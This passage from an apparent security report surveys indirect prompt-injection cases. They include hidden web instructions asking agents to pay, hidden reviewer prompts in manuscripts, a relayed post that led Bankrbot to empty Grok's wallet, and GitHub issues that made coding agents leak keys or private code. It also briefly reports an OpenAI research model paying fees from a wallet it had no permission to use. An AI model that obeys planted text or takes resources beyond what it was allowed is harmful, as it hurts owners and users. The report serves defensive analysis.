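To test whether the planted text had any effect, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct instructions at random and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text without markup, the page's source code, the full server response with headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. They checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

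The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent on plain text, reaching 8 per cent for the three smallest models. It was 1.1 per cent for source code and snapshots, and 0.2 per cent for full responses. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

The researchers attribute the difference to markup, which shows when text comes from a hidden part of the page, whereas in plain text it looks like everything else. Errors also account for part of the difference. Source code and full responses were often too long for the models, and 20 and 26 per cent of those trials, respectively, ended in errors. The snapshots give a fairer comparison because only 3.5 per cent of those trials failed, and the models still obeyed less than a third as often as they did on plain text.

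An agent reading open fields may not get that benefit. A memo fetched through a programming interface usually arrives as a bare string, and a planted comment on a web page sits in the same markup as an honest one. The models in this test also had no tools, so the test can't show what an agent would have done next. Most of the sampled text was crude, and instructions that researchers write to succeed can work considerably better (see "Experiments with planted instructions, and defences that filter what is read").

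### Google's scan and newer ones

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It first searched for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. This method can sort matches faster than manual checking alone, although Khodayari and colleagues note that a language model used as a detector may also be vulnerable to planted instructions.

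Google sorted the text it found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious text meant to steal data or destroy files. Most of it seemed to come from individual site authors experimenting or joking. The attempts at theft were unsophisticated, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

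Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Monthly editions also vary in size, between 2 and 3 billion pages. The figure is weak evidence of a trend, and it doesn't cover social media, which Google left for a separate study.

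Andrews examined headers from 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, 7,271 used it to point them to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites tried to plant instructions, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A detector that relied on header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 other sites.

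Two further scans covered llms.txt, a file where a site can offer information to AI systems. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, found two attempts among 113,457 sites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 files and reports "a few". These newer scans suggest that hostile text is still a tiny part of what websites write for AI systems. But normally only a site's operator can set its headers or its llms.txt file, so the scans add almost no evidence about fields that anyone can write in.

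### Pages that ask agents to pay

Khodayari and colleagues list no purposes that involve payment, but two security companies found examples in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction and another that steered agents towards a donation link. Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Many pranks also share a template, so copying alone could explain the repetition.

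In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a site posing as documentation for a software library. The site used hidden text to tell agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, or to send about 0.0012 ether to a given address. It also openly asked human visitors for the money. Zscaler traced the operator to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site.

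These were real attacks, but they have no known victims among agents. The Ethereum address had received payments, all larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks those payments may come from earlier frauds. Card payments would not appear on a blockchain, so the address's records can't show whether anyone paid. Zscaler got four of 26 models to pay in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit.

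Later accounts have misreported this as proven harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes financial losses to the campaigns. Zscaler reports no such losses, but its phrase "measurable real-world impact", which refers to the sandbox results, is easy to misread as a claim of actual losses.

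The small price may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that sums of $1 to $5 would stay within most agents' spending limits. If so, a cap on each payment would not have stopped the fraud, but an allowlist of recipients would have.

Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a site where people track their cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text contained an instruction for models to rank the copy first, along with invented trust ratings. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake. A phrase search could find this page because it contains an instruction to models, but the search would have missed it if the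 operator had included only the invented ratings.

### Hidden text in manuscripts

When an AI system helps review a research manuscript, the manuscript is much like a text field anyone can fill in, because the author controls every word. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has added an AI-generated review to the human reviews of every submission. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint site arXiv, using white or tiny text.

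Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, confirmed 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no such papers on four other preprint sites. The count is a lower bound because authors can hide instructions in the version they submit for review and remove them before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders can't scan private submission systems.

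One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, as the telltale phrases in job adverts do, and all 18 papers contained requests for favourable treatment. Lin still avoids calling this deliberate fraud, partly because the near-identical wording suggests that many authors copied it from one another.

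There is little sign that these particular instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them on a language model. The model still listed weaknesses in the paper it reviewed, and would have rated that paper highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Other hidden text has raised scores in controlled studies, so these weak results may be due more to poor wording than to AI reviewers' resistance to hidden instructions.

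Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text software reads from an image of the page, since a mismatch reveals hidden passages. This would catch all the hiding methods reported so far, but authors can influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. Neither a phrase search nor Lin's comparison would flag these papers, because everything in them is visible and none of it is a command.

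## Case reports: wallet agents that obeyed public posts

No AI agent is known to have fallen victim to the web pages Zscaler found asking agents for money. But on 4 May 2026, a post on the social network X led an AI agent to send a stranger 3 billion units of a token called DRB, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

The transfer involved two AI systems. Grok, made by xAI, answers people on X who tag its account. Bankrbot, run by the company Bankr, carries out plain-language orders to send, swap or launch tokens, some of which it takes from posts on X.

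### How a post became a payment

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pieces the events together from posts on X and the transaction record:

1. A stranger tagged Grok in a post that contained a payment order in disguised form.
2. Grok's public reply restated the order in plain English and tagged Bankrbot.
3. Bankrbot took the reply as an order from Grok's account, which had a wallet with Bankr.
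4. Bankrbot sent the tokens from that wallet to the stranger's address on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The attacker's X account disappeared within minutes.

Grok had a wallet because Bankr automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with its service. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered this one (BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*). This arrangement is reasonable for most accounts, since the person who writes the posts also owns the money. But a model writes Grok's posts in reply to strangers, so anyone who could get it to write a suitable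 sentence could spend from Grok's wallet.

The reply came from Grok's account, so it would have passed a check on authorship without the attacker having to steal a key or forge a name. Bankrbot could tell which account had posted the order but not that a stranger had supplied its content.

Bankr calls this a prompt injection. It is an unusual one, because Grok may simply have done what its user asked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker allegedly asked Grok to restate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. The harm came from the authority Bankrbot gave to Grok's reply.

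This makes the attack hard to stop by filtering text. A filter on Grok's side would have had to detect the disguised instruction, and a filter on Bankrbot's side would have found only an ordinary payment order. Data-flow tracking, which labels each value by its source and restricts how values from untrusted sources may be used, could in principle have stopped the payment. However, the label would have had to stay attached when Grok reworded the text and when the text passed from one company's system to another's. A simpler defence would have been for Bankr not to treat Grok's replies as commands, as it had done before.

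### The safeguard lost in a rewrite

Grok's replies had already led Bankrbot to create new tokens in March 2025, and Bankrbot then stopped interacting with Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in an automated incident monitor, classed this as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

After the theft, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded rule to ignore replies from Grok. The rule was meant to prevent one language model's output from steering another, as happened here. Bankr's developers didn't carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent.

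The defence was ordinary code that didn't depend on a model's judgement, and it worked until someone removed it by accident. A routine test that sent a payment order from Grok's account to a copy of the new agent would have exposed the gap before release.

Bankr has since reinstated its block on Grok's account in a stricter form. This closes the route used on 4 May, but the block applies only to that account. Any other X account that has a Bankr wallet and posts a model's replies to strangers could have the same weakness.

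0xDeployer also pointed owners to several other controls. CryptoSlate describes these as already available, while BeInCrypto reports that Bankr rolled them out after the theft. A later support page, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, lists more. The last column below compares each control with the facts of the DRB transfer:

| Control | Default | Would it have stopped the DRB transfer? |
|---|---|---|
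| Block on replies from Grok | On | Yes |
| Switch that disables orders from X replies | Optional | Yes, if someone had used it |
| Limit per transaction | $500 | Yes |
| Limit per 24 hours | $500 | Yes |
| List of permitted recipients | Off | Yes, unless the attacker's address was on it |
| Pause on all transactions | Off | Yes, if someone had used it |
| Ban on arbitrary contract calls | Off | Probably not, since named operations still work |
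| Restrictions on API keys (read-only use, permitted internet addresses, permitted recipients) | Set for each key | No, since the order came through X |

Restrictions on API keys, the passwords that let programs use a service, protect owners whose own software sends orders to Bankr, but they don't apply to orders that arrive in public replies.

The spending limits look more useful here. At $500 a day, an attacker would have needed almost a year to take $174,000. The money moved in a single transfer, so either these limits did not yet exist in May or they did not apply to Grok's wallet. The section "Limits on what an agent may do: tests and deployed use" covers how well limits and recipient lists work elsewhere.

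Defaults mattered more than usual in this case because Grok's wallet had no administrator to turn on optional protections.

### What the accounts dispute

Reports disagree about how the wallet came to have such broad permissions. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker first sent it a Bankr Club Membership, a collectible token, which activated the agent's full transfer tools. CryptoSlate says the attacker identified a membership token already in the wallet, and treats the token as only part of the explanation. In a statement quoted by BeInCrypto, Bankr blames the prompt injection and doesn't mention the token. Live Bitcoin News cites a post in which Grok linked the attack to the token's arrival, but a language model's account of an attack on its own wallet is weak evidence.

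If the gift did widen the wallet's permissions, Bankr had a second design flaw. Anyone can send tokens to a wallet, so a service that grants powers to whoever holds a certain token lets strangers expand the powers of someone else's wallet. An owner who had limited an agent's powers could lose that protection without doing anything. Requiring the owner to approve each new power would fix this.

The attacker's post has also been deleted, so CryptoSlate relied on what other people on X wrote about it. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the attack to see whether a particular filter would have caught it. The transfer isn't in doubt, because the blockchain recorded it.

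Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News and BeInCrypto both report about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and the AI Incident Database reports about $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary, gives that full range. All of these estimates multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but selling 3 billion units of a minor token at once may bring in much less.

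0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Some reports described the remaining 20 per cent as an informal bug bounty, the reward companies pay to people who report security flaws. The DRB Task Force called it outright theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details. If this is right, the recovery is a poor guide to what victims can normally expect, because it depended on the community being able to identify the attacker.

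According to the AI Incident Database, linked funds were "later returned or converted", but there appears to be no public statement on what happened to the last 20 per cent, about $35,000 at that day's price.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make compensation less dependent on luck. The company that provides an agent would deposit money in a smart contract and promise, for example, that the agent will never pay anyone outside an approved list. If a user complained and the agent's recorded actions showed a breach, the contract would pay the user. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. It also relies on the user to notice the breach and file a claim, and it is hard to say who would have counted as the user of Grok's wallet.

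### Fourteen more wallets

Later in May, an attacker gained access to 14 Bankr users' wallets in a larger breach. The security company SlowMist, in its public list of cryptocurrency hacks, puts the loss at $440,000 and attributes the breach to prompt injection that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. If that explanation were correct, this would be a bigger theft through public posts than the one on 4 May.

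There are good reasons to doubt it. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Bankr told the affected users to abandon their wallets and create new ones, because the attacker might already have their private keys or recovery phrases (lists of words that can restore a wallet). With those, an attacker could empty a wallet without tricking an agent. In addition, the attack on Grok worked only because Grok's own account posted the order. Each wallet belongs to a separate X account, so the same trick would not by itself have given access to 14 others.

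SlowMist's description closely resembles the events of 4 May, so its entry may have merged the two cases. The Cryptonomist gives a different total, $150,000, which Bankr promised to reimburse. Until Bankr or an independent investigator explains how the attacker got in, this seems best counted as a theft with an unknown cause.

### A contest: Freysa

In November 2024, well before the Grok case, a stranger's message persuaded an agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000. Freysa was a game, so this wasn't theft. Its developers gave a language model control of a prize pool and told it to protect the money, then invited people to pay for the chance to persuade it to release the funds.

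According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10 and each further message cost 0.78 per cent more, up to a cap of $4,500. The developers added 70 per cent of the fees to the pool. The winner misled the model about what its payment tool did, so it released the money while apparently following its instructions.

In *0xfreysa/agent*, software developer Simon Willison counted 195 participants and 482 messages in the Freysa contest. He is generally sceptical of such challenges when the developers keep the model's instructions hidden. Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so the contest was a fair, if informal, test against people who knew the defence they faced.

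One of the 482 messages succeeded, but the contest can't show how often the winning approach would have worked if repeated, because the game ended at the first success. The fees also kept the number of attempts down. By the end, a message cost $444.36, so sending one made financial sense only if its chance of winning was better than about one in 106. Posting a message to Grok usually costs nothing, so an attacker can keep trying even when the odds are much worse.

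Freysa also differs from an agent that reads text anyone can write because the participants were its users and typed their messages directly to it, so this wasn't an indirect prompt injection. Still, it shows that telling a model to guard money is a weak control when the model also decides what counts as guarding it. Ordinary code could have blocked every outgoing transfer, though that would have ended the game.

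### A mistake: Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. ForkLog reports that he told it to turn this into $1 million and gave it an account on X. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and assigned the token's trading fees to the agent's wallet, which also received 5 per cent of the token supply as a gift.

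Soon afterwards, an X user asked Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, saying that an uncle needed medical treatment. The agent sent the user its entire holding of the new token.

A stranger's public request prompted the transfer, but the size of the transfer seems to have had a different cause. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026), a brief news item, says that a crash had erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet working, so the agent mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. The user had asked for a small sum and had no obvious way of knowing about the crash, so this looks like an error by the agent rather than a theft.

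If the story about the uncle was false, it was also a small case of information injection, and a filter for hidden commands would have found nothing in it. A cap on the size of each transfer would have limited the damage either way.

The reported losses vary even more than in the Grok case. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and over $420,000 later. The recipient sold them for only about $40,000, or 16 per cent of their value at the time of the transfer, because there weren't enough buyers. This is a reason to be cautious about the $174,000 figure in the Grok case too.

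Mistakes like this are more common than attacks in public reports of harm by AI agents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. They rebuilt many incidents offline and tested agents based on five current models in them. For every model, the incidents without an attacker caused more harm than the prompt injections. Someone who gives an agent a wallet therefore needs controls that guard against mistakes as well as attacks.

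### Losses with other causes

News reports often give the wrong cause for an agent's failure. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 and found that the sources contradicted two more.

Two cases from 2026 can look like thefts through planted text but don't belong with them:

- On 26 June an OpenAI research model paid fees on an Ethereum test network from a wallet it had no permission to use, but Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model went looking for a funded wallet itself after failing to get free test tokens.
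- On 11 May hackers apparently took over the X account of Keith Gill, an investor known as Roaring Kitty, and promoted a new token that cost buyers about $2.86 million, but this required a hijacked account, and SlowMist's entry doesn't identify any of the buyers as AI agents.

### No known theft through a memo or token name

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a theft to an agent that obeyed text in a payment memo or a token's name. In the Grok case, the instruction came through a post and a reply. The membership token may have mattered, but only because of the permissions attached to it. Lobstar Wilde held a token that strangers had named after it, but the request for money came through X.

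One likely reason is that the developers had set up both agents to respond to people on X. Fewer agents read memos and can also send money.

Thefts through memos would also be harder to recognise. Grok's reply was public, so onlookers could connect it with the transfer. If an agent obeyed a memo, the blockchain would show both the memo and the payment, but only the agent's private logs could show that the memo had caused the payment. An owner who didn't keep those logs might see a payment to an unfamiliar address and blame a software bug.

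## Case reports: public issue trackers, with all the cases compared

Attacks through GitHub issues are easier to reconstruct than a theft through a payment memo would be, because the issue, the agent's reply and often the workflow's log are public. In the best-documented attack with victims, in February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool. The credential very probably leaked through an AI agent that Cline's developers had set up to read incoming issues.

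### What makes an issue tracker attractive

Some GitHub workflows start an agent whenever someone opens an issue, so an attacker can decide when the agent runs without anyone on the project doing anything. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) contrasts this with text planted on a web page, which has no effect until an agent happens to visit.

Such an agent nearly always holds something worth stealing, because it needs a paid key to use its language model in addition to the workflow's usual credentials. It also tends to reply in public, so an attacker who gets a key into a comment or a public log can read it there without running a server to receive it.

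Attackers can also prepare by reading a public repository's workflow files, which show the agent's model, standing instructions and tools. Anyone can copy the repository and practise on the copy. Developers should therefore expect adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request (a proposed code change) from an outsider's copy of the repository, though Guan notes that some projects override this. In the Cline case, an issue triggered the workflow, which had access to its secrets.

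### Cline: from an issue to an unauthorised release

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues and write first replies. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it ran on Anthropic's Claude, any GitHub user could start it, and it could run commands on the machine that hosted it. The workflow's formal permissions let it read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret it held directly was the key for Claude.

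In practice it could reach much more, because the workflow shared stored files with another one that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who controlled the first workflow could use those files to interfere with the nightly one, which held the credentials for publishing Cline on npm, a registry from which developers install software packages, and in two stores for editor extensions. The security researcher Adnan Khan points out in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that these credentials worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

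Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository, and Claude carried out the planted commands in every attempt. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of only 1.6 per cent for text found on the web, but Khan was writing for a specific agent whose instructions were public.

The accounts by Khan and Cline agree on the main dates. The entry for 28 January comes from Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent reconstruction from public GitHub records:

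- 1 January 2026: Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately. Three further attempts, the last on 7 February, brought no reply except an automatic ticket number.
- 28 January: An unknown GitHub user opened a hostile issue in Cline's repository and closed it about five minutes later.
- 31 January to 3 February: Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan considers a sign of tampering.
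- 9 February: Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.
- 10 February: Someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline.
- 11 February: Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and had found no unauthorised releases.
- 17 February: At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the old npm credential to publish cline 2.3.0. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and then revoked the credential.

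The old credential still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one. Its staff had checked npm's page of the organisation's active tokens, which listed none, but that page didn't show the exposed token. Trying the old token would have been a surer test. Cline had also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied to Cline's own release process, and anyone with the token could publish without going through it.

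Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), the security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considers the overall impact low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Cline says the release never affected its editor extensions.

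The advisory, listed in OSV's vulnerability database as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes an unauthorised publication with a compromised token. Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating. The harm was small only because the person with the token chose a harmless addition. They could have sent any program to the same computers. If Cline had made the same mistake with a credential for one of the extension stores, the release could have reached far more people, since Cline had recently celebrated five million installations there.

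#### Did the issue cause the theft?

The thief probably obtained the token through the issue-reading agent, though nobody has proved it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that there is no public confirmation of how the token was obtained, and Khan calls the agent only the most obvious route. Bargury is more confident. He recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive and found that its text closely followed Khan's tests, but he couldn't recover the scripts that would show exactly what the attacker's code did. Still, the hostile issue, the odd failures a few days later, the anonymous email and the use of the token fit together well, and no other explanation has much support.

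Bargury's dates also show that the hostile issue came 12 days before Khan's article, so the article didn't prompt the theft. The attacker more likely learned the method from Khan's test repository, which Khan confirmed had been public. Cline had known of the flaw for 27 days when the issue appeared, so a quick response to the first report would have prevented the attack.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The addition to the package was harmless, and a day earlier the same account had probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. This may well be right, but the people who installed version 2.3.0 had not agreed to be part of a demonstration, so it was still an attack with victims.

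#### Controls that would have held

Khan recommended that Cline stop the issue-reading agent from running commands or changing files, keep shared stored files out of release workflows, and use separate credentials for nightly versions. Any one of these changes would have kept a hostile issue from leading to cline 2.3.0, and none requires the model to recognise an attack. The agent also has little need for a command line to sort issues.

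Cline removed the agent entirely. It also changed its npm publishing so that a workflow can prove its identity to the registry instead of presenting a stored token. Plate warns that this helps only if a project also turns off publishing with the older kind of token.

### Demonstrations that exposed private code

The other issue-tracker cases here are demonstrations by researchers and have no known victims. In two of them, the agent had access to private repositories and published what it found.

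In 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official connector, which lets a language model work with a user's GitHub account. An outsider could write an issue in one of the user's public repositories. BeyondMachines explains that the issue had no effect until the user asked the agent to review the open issues, which is a normal request. The agent then read the user's private repositories and put information from them into a public pull request.

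In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. Hostile text is hard to keep out of a public issue tracker, so the practical options are to limit what the agent can read or where it can write. If the owner had given the connector access only to the public repository, this issue could not have leaked any private data.

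All three conditions were present again in July 2026, when the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a demonstration attack on GitHub's new Agentic Workflows. This feature lets developers describe a task in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow started when GitHub automation assigned the issue, and the agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The agent posted the introductory file from a private repository as a public comment.

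Noma used its own repositories, and the leaked file was a test file. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a critical vulnerability open to an "unauthenticated" attacker. The word "unauthenticated" is a slight overstatement, because opening a GitHub issue requires an account, and in the tested set-up something also had to assign the issue. Both conditions are still easy to meet in a project that assigns new issues automatically.

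Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the planted instruction when Noma presented it alone, but followed it after a small change of wording. GitHub also advises developers to give agents the fewest permissions they need, and its design can pass an agent's writing through a separate, restricted step. Neither protection helped here, because the workflow's author had given the agent broad read access and allowed public comments.

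GitHub responded slowly, and mostly by changing its documentation. Noma had proposed a note warning teams about sharing access between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added the note at the time of disclosure and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up, but had issued no security advisory or CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws).

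### Demonstrations that exposed credentials

Stolen credentials are more dangerous than a leaked file because the thief can keep using them. Between April and August 2026, three sets of disclosures showed agents from the largest AI companies revealing credentials to people whose only access was posting on GitHub.

#### Comment and Control

Guan's work, some of it done with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, covered three products. SecurityWeek gives a matching account of the first two.

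Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for security flaws, read the title of a pull request. Guan used that title to obtain the project's Anthropic key and a GitHub token, which the agent published as if they were a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and paid $100. It replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked one command Guan had used, and added warnings to its documentation. Guan objects that other commands do the same job, so a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete.

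Google's Gemini CLI Action read issues and their comments. It published its own Gemini key in a public comment, and Google paid $1,337.

GitHub's Copilot agent starts only when somebody assigns it an issue. Guan's issue looked harmless on the page, so the person assigning it had no reason to refuse. The agent then published four credentials in a pull request. GitHub closed Guan's report, saying the problem was already known and that it couldn't reproduce the result. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, called the problem an architectural limitation and paid $500.

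The Copilot result is the most useful for judging defences, because GitHub had not relied on the model alone. It filtered secrets out of the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned changes for credentials before publishing them, and used a firewall to allow only approved sites. Guan got past all three. The filter covered only part of the running software, and the scan looked for known patterns. The firewall gave little protection because it had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work and anyone can read a public pull request.

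#### Claude Code's GitHub action

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes two problems with Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub action, the workflow component that Cline used. By default, the action checked that whoever started the agent had permission to change the repository, but the check let every automated account through, including accounts that outsiders had created. Separately, Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent.

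Either weakness could expose credentials to someone who opened an issue and eventually let that person change the project's code. Anthropic used the action in the same repository where it develops it, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that relied on it. RyotaK showed this was possible with a test commit and published the findings in June, after Anthropic had addressed them.

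Anthropic fixed the faulty check four days after the report of 12 January. The unsafe example took much longer to fix, with several rounds of changes and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, restricted how the agent could use GitHub's command-line tool, removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts, and made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow began. It rated the flaws 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total.

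RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the agent, and reports finding around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. Since one researcher found so many, it would be unwise to rely on that system alone to protect a valuable credential from attacks through public issues.

#### The vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed a further set of flaws in late July and presented them in full at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents on the companies' own repositories, with default settings. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) says that a single hostile issue could be enough for an attack.

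| Product | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Three flaws in succession, each found after Anthropic had fixed the one before | Several patches, new security features and a CVE number, CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Commands could reach secrets that Google had tried to keep from them | Severity rating of 10 out of 10; redesign of how the agent decides what to trust |
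| Codex (OpenAI) | A first run could leave files that a second run, with more privileges, treated as trusted | Separate, isolated jobs for the two runs |

The Anthropic case shows the risk of partial fixes. Claude Code already ran commands through 23 checks when Meged found the first flaw. Anthropic then removed the agent's command line, but Meged got secrets out through read operations that the product approved automatically. A developer who had carefully listed the permitted tools could have missed these operations, because the product added its own exceptions. Meged advises anyone deploying an agent to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

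OpenAI's fix looks more robust because it doesn't depend on detecting malicious input. If the second job never loads what the first one wrote, it doesn't matter how the attacker worded the issue.

### Whether "misconfigured" is a fair answer

Vendors can reply to many of these reports that the customer set the product up badly. Expert Insights calls the workflow in GitLost "misconfigured", and GitHub changed its documentation rather than its software, which suggests a similar view. This reply has some merit, because GitHub had advised developers to limit permissions, and an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code.

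The argument is much weaker for Claude Code's GitHub action. Anthropic warned in its documentation that letting anyone start the agent was risky, but suggested that this could be acceptable for sorting issues if the workflow had very few permissions. Anthropic's official example used this setup, and RyotaK showed that even these permissions were too many. Many projects followed the example and so had the same weakness. Cline also let anyone start its agent, but gave it far more tools than the task required.

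Customer error is an even weaker explanation for Meged's results, because the vendors had configured the tested repositories themselves. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not set up their own agents safely, a volunteer maintaining a small project is unlikely to do better by following the documentation.

Treating a flaw as a configuration issue can also leave users without a warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number for Guan's findings, so people with older versions were not told of the risk. A CVE number would have suited Claude Code Security Review, because Anthropic had changed the software. It suits GitLost less well, because no update can withdraw permissions that a workflow's author has granted. Notifying the owners of affected workflows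 directly would help more.

### All the cases compared

The table below covers these cases and the wallet cases, including the theft from Grok's wallet through Bankrbot. It leaves out the theft from the 14 other Bankr wallets because the cause is unknown. For each case, the last column names one control that would have interrupted the sequence of events investigators describe.

| Case | Who could write | What started the agent | Authority it held | How harm left the system | Attack or demonstration | Loss | Control that would have broken the chain |
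|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | Anyone who paid a fee | A player's message | Release of the prize pool | Payment to the winner | Contest | About $47,000, as a prize | Code that blocks outgoing payments, which would have ended the game |
| GitHub connector, 2025 | Anyone with a GitHub account | The owner's request to review issues | Access to the owner's private repositories | Public pull request | Demonstration | None | Access to the public repository only |
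| Cline, February 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | A new issue | Running commands, with indirect reach to publishing credentials | Unauthorised release on npm | Attack | About 4,000 downloads of the altered version | No command line or file changes for the agent |
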